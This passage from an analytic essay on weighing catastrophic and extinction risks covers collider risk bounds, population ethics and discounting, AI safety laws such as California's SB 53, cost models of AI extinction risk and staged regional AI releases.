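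Kent also compared the bound with British policy on nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it fell below 1 in a million a year. A nuclear waste accident would typically kill about five people. Killing 6 billion is roughly a billion times as bad if every death counts the same, so Kent concluded that the yearly probability of a global catastrophe should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵. This step is less convincing because the British figure limits individual risk, and a hazard that gave everyone on Earth a risk just below 1 in a million would satisfy it. The figure supports Kent's conclusion only if it also reflects how many expected deaths the government would accept from one site.

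Such a strict limit also ignores what society gains by taking the risk. Kent concedes that collider research could have a greater than 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. That possibility might justify taking the risk, though it would not make the risk negligible.

Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare artificial risks with natural ones. Kent puts the yearly risk of human extinction from an asteroid at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below 1 in a billion a year. That allows up to eight expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Kent replies that an unavoidable natural risk does not justify imposing an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people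 die of natural causes.

The limits decision makers have had in mind were much looser. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had exceeded 3 in a million. With the world population of the time, that is about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent could find no calculation behind the figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up and that it was far too high as an estimate of the risk. If the report is accurate, though, Compton regarded a risk of that size as roughly the most the war effort could justify.

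### Extra weight for very large disasters

Sunstein would consider more than expected deaths. Of three hazards with 200 expected deaths each, he gives priority to the one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million Americans. The toll is again a million times its expected value, so an exponent of 1.2 makes this rare disaster 16 times as bad as 200 certain deaths.

Much of the ranking's appeal may come from what would happen to the survivors. If two-thirds of Americans died, the rest would lose relatives, hospitals and perhaps a working government. A harm that killed everyone would leave no survivors to suffer these losses. If only people alive today count, a disaster that killed 90 per cent of them could be worse per death than one that killed them all. Sunstein's judgement therefore extends to extinction only if extinction involves some further loss.

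In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three other reasons to take precautions against worst cases. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may unjustifiably delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And for some hazards, nobody knows the probabilities. The first two reasons concern mistakes in applying ordinary expected values, so they support paying more attention to extinction even if every death counts the same. The third limits all the calculations above, which start from a known probability or at least an upper bound on it.

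### People who would never be born

The missing loss may be that of later generations, whom Fleurbaey would count directly instead of giving extra weight to deaths that coincide.

Kent roughly estimated that extinction now would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, assuming humanity would otherwise last another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living for 100 years. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of about 100 billion lives. The expected loss from the independent risks, or from the harm to the known group, is still about 8,000 lives, because the rest of humanity would carry on. The universal harm is therefore by far the worst of the three, even without any aversion to a spread in the death toll. Future lives make extinction about ten million times worse in Kent's calculation, which tightens his limit from 1 in 10¹⁵ a year to 1 in 10²².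 If only the deaths of 8 billion people counted, the exponent would have to be about 1.7 to have the same effect.

The two approaches also disagree about the value of leaving a few survivors. Kent asks whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet remained habitable. With an exponent of 1.2, the last 1 per cent of deaths accounts for only about 1.2 per cent of the badness of extinction, so anyone who answers yes must be considering something other than the death toll.

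Suppose a refuge would keep 10,000 people alive if the universal harm struck. If those people could rebuild the population, the refuge would make possible nearly all the future lives that extinction would prevent. Yet it hardly matters by any of the standards applied to the three hazards, since it would reduce expected deaths by 0.01 and the standard deviation of deaths by about 10, and would make individual risks very slightly less equal.

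#### Why a fixed population cannot settle the matter

Counting later generations is harder than Fleurbaey's reply suggests, because his model has a fixed population in which everyone has some level of well-being in every state of the world. It is unclear what level to assign to people who are never born because humanity dies out first. If the analyst gives them zero, the same level as people who die, then preventing a birth is as bad as a death. Leaving them out means that their absence doesn't count as a loss. Either way, the analyst has decided how bad extinction is before using the model to rank anything.

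A planner who wants to compare populations of different sizes needs a further principle. Suppose 8 billion people are alive today and 100 billion more will follow if humanity survives. A full life is worth 1, and a life that extinction cuts short is worth ½. Extinction then lowers total well-being by 104 billion, and it lowers the average over everyone who lives from now on from 1 to ½. If 1,000 billion people would have followed instead, extinction would lower the total by almost ten times as much but the average by the same amount.

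*Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Mejean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) uses "number-dampened" utilitarian functions, which multiply average well-being by a function of population size. This allows positions between average and total utilitarianism. The paper's model of climate policy includes a risk of extinction, so the main trade-off may be between present consumption and the existence of future generations.

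*How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, from the Paris School of Economics, summarises a climate model with a risk of catastrophe. In the model, a strong preference for a large population always leads to more ambitious climate policy. When that preference is strongest, limiting warming to 2°C is almost always the best of the three policies compared, even if the risk is low. A stronger preference for redistribution between generations at first weakens climate policy. How much to spend on preventing a catastrophe in this model depends heavily on whether a larger population is better, which neither risk equity nor catastrophe avoidance addresses.

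### Catastrophe avoidance and discounting

Even a planner who values future people as highly as present ones must allow for the chance that those future people will never exist. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds up the expected utility of everyone who will ever live, assuming a constant risk of extinction, and finds that this risk becomes part of the discount rate. If the population grows fast enough to outpace the risk, the expected total is infinite and cannot guide a choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that adding a constant background risk of extinction raises the discount rate by the size of that risk. Counting the total well-being of the people alive at each date, instead of their average, lowers the discount rate by the rate of population growth.

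Pessimism about extinction risk can weaken the case for prevention. If the risk stays at 1 in 1,000 per year, humanity can expect to survive about 1,000 more years. If it stays at 1 in 100, that falls to about 100 years, so with a stable population, surviving this year's danger is worth only a tenth as much. It is worth much more if humanity can make itself safe afterwards.

Bommier and Zuber found that catastrophe avoidance can itself be a source of discounting. Their multiplicative welfare function treats all generations equally, but it can discount the future substantially even when the probability of extinction is infinitesimally small. Suppose that every generation has well-being u and that each has a chance h of being the last. The weight on a generation's well-being is then

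(1 − h)(1 − εu)

times the weight on the generation before it. If εu is 0.1 and h is one in a million, each generation counts 10 per cent less than the previous one, almost entirely because of catastrophe avoidance. When ε is positive, well-being matters most if few other people ever live. The first generation exists even if humanity dies out early, whereas the hundredth exists only if 99 others came before it.

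A planner who uses this function may still make large sacrifices to prevent extinction. In the example, reducing the chance that the present generation is the last by one in a billion is worth giving up about 0.0009 of that generation's well-being. A planner who added up well-being and discounted each generation by 10 per cent would give up only 9 billionths of it. The multiplicative function leads to a larger sacrifice because a long future is almost certain here, so the function gives little weight to the present generation's well-being.

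Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, compare the two kinds of planner in a model of economic growth in which pollution can cause a collapse. They show that if pollution does no harm, either planner's preferences can fit the same economy with the same interest rate. A government therefore cannot use interest rates alone to decide which planner to imitate, even though in the example above one would sacrifice 100,000 times as much as the other to prevent extinction.

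## How AI safety rules and cost estimates weigh harms to everyone

Three American states include a number of casualties in their legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk. Economists and philosophers have also estimated how much risk of extinction from AI society should accept, or how much it should pay to reduce that risk. These definitions and formulas imply a position on Keeney's conflict, though none of them were meant to resolve it.

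### More than 50 casualties in a single incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

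The final version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) uses the same definition. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An Illinois law with a virtually identical definition takes effect the same day, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly summary.

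In California and New York, the largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under California's SB 53 the government trusts companies to design their own risk management but has the power to check their claims. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

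California's and New York's AI safety laws set no limit on any individual's risk, and their definitions treat an incident that kills 51 people the same as one that kills everybody. FERC's guidelines for dams, by contrast, limit both individual risk and the probability of large accidents. Both states' legislatures say that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". If "scale" means expected harm, this standard calls for as much care over frequent small accidents as over a rare disaster with the same expected harm. A developer could still set stricter rules for larger death tolls in its own framework.

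Minimising the probability of an incident with more than 50 casualties would be a poor way for a regulator to avoid catastrophes. Suppose the regulator compared three hazards, each with 100 expected deaths. The first kills 100 people in separate incidents, the second kills 100 people together for certain, and the third has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million. The regulator would rank the first hazard best because it never crosses the threshold. The third would rank above the second, even though it could kill a million people, because it is far less likely to cross the threshold. The states do not tell anyone to minimise this probability, so the example shows only what could go wrong if an agency used the definition that way.

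It can also be unclear what counts as one incident. Stefánsson discusses a similar definition by the philosopher Martin Peterson, in which an outcome is catastrophic if its utility falls below some threshold. If a higher speed limit causes 155 extra road deaths over four months, society might view the deaths as a single outcome of that decision, and therefore as a catastrophe, even though no individual crash is catastrophic. A faulty update to an AI model might cause 60 unconnected deaths over a year. Neither California nor New York defines "single incident", so it is unclear whether these deaths would count as one. The reporting rules depend less on the number of people harmed, because a loss of control that kills or injures even one person is reportable.

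### Estimates based on each person's own risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) models a representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent and arises after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline also sets the value of a life at $10 million, about 180 times an American's yearly consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

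Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the best level of spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP. If the model also counts a future generation as large as the present one, it rises to 29.5 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent, but in a third of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

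These sums are large because governments already place a high value on safety. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States.

The representative person's choice depends on their own chance of dying, which Jones models in the same way as the risk of death from Covid-19. The result would therefore be the same if AI gave each person a separate 1 per cent risk of dying instead of a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. Jones does not make this comparison, but it follows from the model. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is neutral about whether deaths coincide for the same reason. The model also cannot be used to assess risk equity, because everyone in it is alike.

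A planner could adjust the value of a life to reflect the size of the death toll. If badness is proportional to the toll raised to the power 1.2, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is about 2.5 times as bad as a separate 1 per cent risk of death for each person. With the road study's exponent of 0.84, it is about half as bad. Multiplying Jones's value of life by these factors would change the best level of spending to about 26 and 8 per cent of GDP respectively. The exponent matters less here than it did for a one-in-a-million hazard, because the death of everyone is only 100 times the expected toll.

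#### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also starts from individual prospects, but asks whether and when to launch AI far more capable than people. The paper counts only people who are alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

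(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch would add only 20 years of life, the same calculation gives a limit of about 33 per cent.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow safety research to reduce the risk over time. Under many assumptions, the best policy in these models is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Some of the models also include risk aversion, but only each person's aversion to losing their own years of life. With the degree of risk aversion Bostrom takes from health economics, the limit on acceptable risk in the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years would fall only to about 93 per cent.

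These calculations do not depend on how many people die together. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 90 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years. It would rank equal to a launch with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 10 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, because people could expect an average of 140 years under either. It would also rank above no launch, which gives an average of 40 years. Bostrom does not discuss this comparison, but anyone who ranks policies by average life expectancy has to accept both conclusions.

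Timing can also affect how equally people share risk. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch because they are more likely to die while waiting. He finds that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay.

An invented example shows how this can produce Keeney's conflict. One frail person has a 20 per cent chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, and six healthy people each have a 0.1 per cent chance. Launching now has a 10 per cent chance of killing all seven, while waiting two years would cut that to 5 per cent. A successful launch prevents all other deaths in the period. Expected deaths are about 0.7 either way. Launching now gives everyone a 10 per cent risk, while waiting gives the frail person a risk of about 39 per cent and the others about 5 per cent each. Launching now shares risk equally but is more catastrophic, because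 either everyone dies or no one does.

### What probability of extinction is tolerable

*The Economics of p(doom)* estimates how much extinction risk a planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. If AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent, the planner should accept a one-off risk of at most 0.28 per cent. If nobody can stop AI development, the planner should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even on AI experts' lowest estimates of it.

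This limit comes from weighing the value of extra consumption against the chance of losing everything, not from a ceiling on individual risk or an acceptable number of deaths. The table compares it with Bostrom's limit and two older limits that nobody proposed for AI.

| Basis for the limit | Highest acceptable chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten expected deaths, Kent's guess at what people would accept for a collider | 1.25 in a billion, once | 10 |
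| FERC's ceiling on individual risk from dams | 1 in 10,000 a year | 800,000 a year |
| Faster growth, in *The Economics of p(doom)* | 0.28 per cent, once | 22 million |
| Longer lives, in Bostrom's simple model | 97 per cent, once | 7.8 billion |

As in the collider case, a ceiling on individual risk does little to limit total deaths. The last two limits differ mainly because they are based on different benefits. In the growth model, extra consumption is worth much less to people who are already rich, so even explosive growth cannot justify a large risk of death. Extra years of life lose value much more slowly in Bostrom's models. Jones reports that in earlier work, too, relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

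A limit for each AI system would also leave the total risk uncontrolled. Stefánsson describes a regulator who ignores many chemicals because the risk from each is trivial, although their combined risk is not. If 1,000 AI systems each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the combined chance would be almost one in a thousand.

### Releasing a system to one region first

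A developer can limit the damage from an unknown flaw by releasing a system to a small group first. Whether this conflicts with risk equity depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. The numbers below are invented, and the conclusions are inferences from Keeney's definitions.

Suppose a country has ten regions with a million people each. After thorough testing, an AI system still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 1 per cent of its users before the developer withdrew it. Releasing the system to the whole country would result in 100 expected deaths. If the developer instead releases it in one region first and fixes any flaw before expanding, expected deaths fall to 10. People in the first region face the same risk as in a national release, and everyone else is safer. The risks are less equal, but nobody has a safety reason to prefer the national release.

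The conflict appears if the developer uses the first region as a substitute for testing. Suppose it releases an early version there that has a 1 in 100 chance of containing the flaw. Expected deaths are again 100, but all of them are in that region. The table compares this policy with the national release and two alternatives, all with 100 expected deaths.

| Policy | Individual risk | Chance of a large toll | Standard deviation of the toll |
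|---|---|---|---|
| Tested version, whole country at once | 1 in 100,000 for everyone | 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths | About 3,160 |
| Early version, one named region first | 1 in 10,000 in that region, 0 elsewhere | 1 in 100 chance of 10,000 deaths | About 995 |
| Early version, first region chosen by lottery | 1 in 100,000 for everyone | 1 in 100 chance of 10,000 deaths | About 995 |
| Ten unrelated systems, one per region | 1 in 100,000 for everyone | About a 1 in 100 chance of 10,000 or more deaths | About 1,000 |

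The early release to a named region is less catastrophic than the national release, but it exposes a tenth of the population to ten times the risk. Different standards give different verdicts:

- A ceiling like FERC's would rule out the regional release, because the risk reaches 1 in 10,000, but would allow the national one.
- An agency that added up each person's risk at the same value per life would be indifferent.
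- Both releases could cause far more than 50 deaths in a single incident, so both would meet the casualty threshold in SB 53.
- A planner who used the loss rule with the squared death toll would prefer the regional release unless the weight on equity, b, exceeded a billion.

Choosing the first region by lottery equalizes the regions' risk beforehand without changing the toll, as opposite fates does for Ann and Bob. A developer could also ask for volunteers, who would at least have chosen the higher risk, but this is a good solution only if the harm is limited to them.

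Releasing to one region also works only if the flaw appears there. If the first stage missed one flaw in ten, the early version would have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people as the tested version, and expected deaths would rise to 190. The first stage could miss a flaw that appears only when many people use a system at once. The harm might also spread beyond the region. Someone there could use the system to make a biological weapon, or the system could evade its developer's control. SB 53 lists both dangers.

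#### Removing the common cause

The last row of the table avoids the conflict just as giving drivers unrelated navigation systems does. Everyone keeps the same risk, and the chance of 100,000 deaths is negligible. The benefit disappears if all ten systems contain the same faulty component.

Using a variety of AI systems can be harmful when a single failure could kill everyone. If ten unrelated systems each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 1 in 100. For such harms, one well-tested system would be safer than ten different ones tested equally well.

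A reliable way to shut a system down could reduce either kind of harm if it worked in time. In the national release, stopping the system after half as many deaths would halve both the largest possible death toll and each person's risk. Moses reports that in September 2026 California's governor ordered agencies to develop recommendations on "kill switches", along with mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting.

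### What can be said without probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities, and Stefánsson objects that nobody has precise ones for AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike with good confidence. For climate change, there may be a lower limit, such as the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe that Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman proposed. Stefánsson thinks the probability is harder still to estimate for AI, because people know a catastrophe is possible but cannot even reliably compare its probability with those of other events.

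Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. But Stefánsson expects that experts would readily admit they are guessing, and doubts that it is wise to base decisions on the exact figures.

Some choices in the regional example are clear even where the planner cannot apply Keeney's definition. Releasing the tested version to one region first never kills more people than releasing it everywhere at once, as long as the first stage reveals any flaw. To choose between releasing the early version in one region and releasing the tested version nationally, the planner needs to know only how much more likely the early version is to be flawed. The regional release has fewer expected deaths if the early version is less than ten times as likely to have the flaw.

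Sometimes a planner can give a range of probabilities. Suppose the chance of a flaw is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the tested version, and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 for the early one. Expected deaths are then between 10 and 1,000 for the national release of the tested version, and between 10 and 500 for the regional release of the early one. Stefánsson describes a cautious rule called maxmin expected utility, which chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable probabilities. If every death counts equally, it selects the regional release. A less cautious version also gives some weight to the most favourable probabilities, but it selects the same policy here because both policies have 10 expected deaths under those probabilities.

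A planner without even a range could compare the policies by their worst outcomes alone. This also favours the regional release, which would cause at most 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000. But the rule is least useful for harms to everyone, because it treats two policies as equally bad if both could conceivably lead to extinction, even when one is obviously much safer.

Stefánsson also suggests postponing a decision until better evidence arrives, or choosing a policy that is easy to change. A regional release is easy to change because the developer can stop after the first stage. Delay has drawbacks, however, and Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence might prevent.

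The state laws can be seen as a way of gathering evidence before setting stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 this way, as a response to the danger of regulating too early or too late. Reports of smaller incidents may help regulators estimate how often safeguards fail. They are less useful for estimating the chance of extinction, because regulators would have to infer it from failures that people survived.
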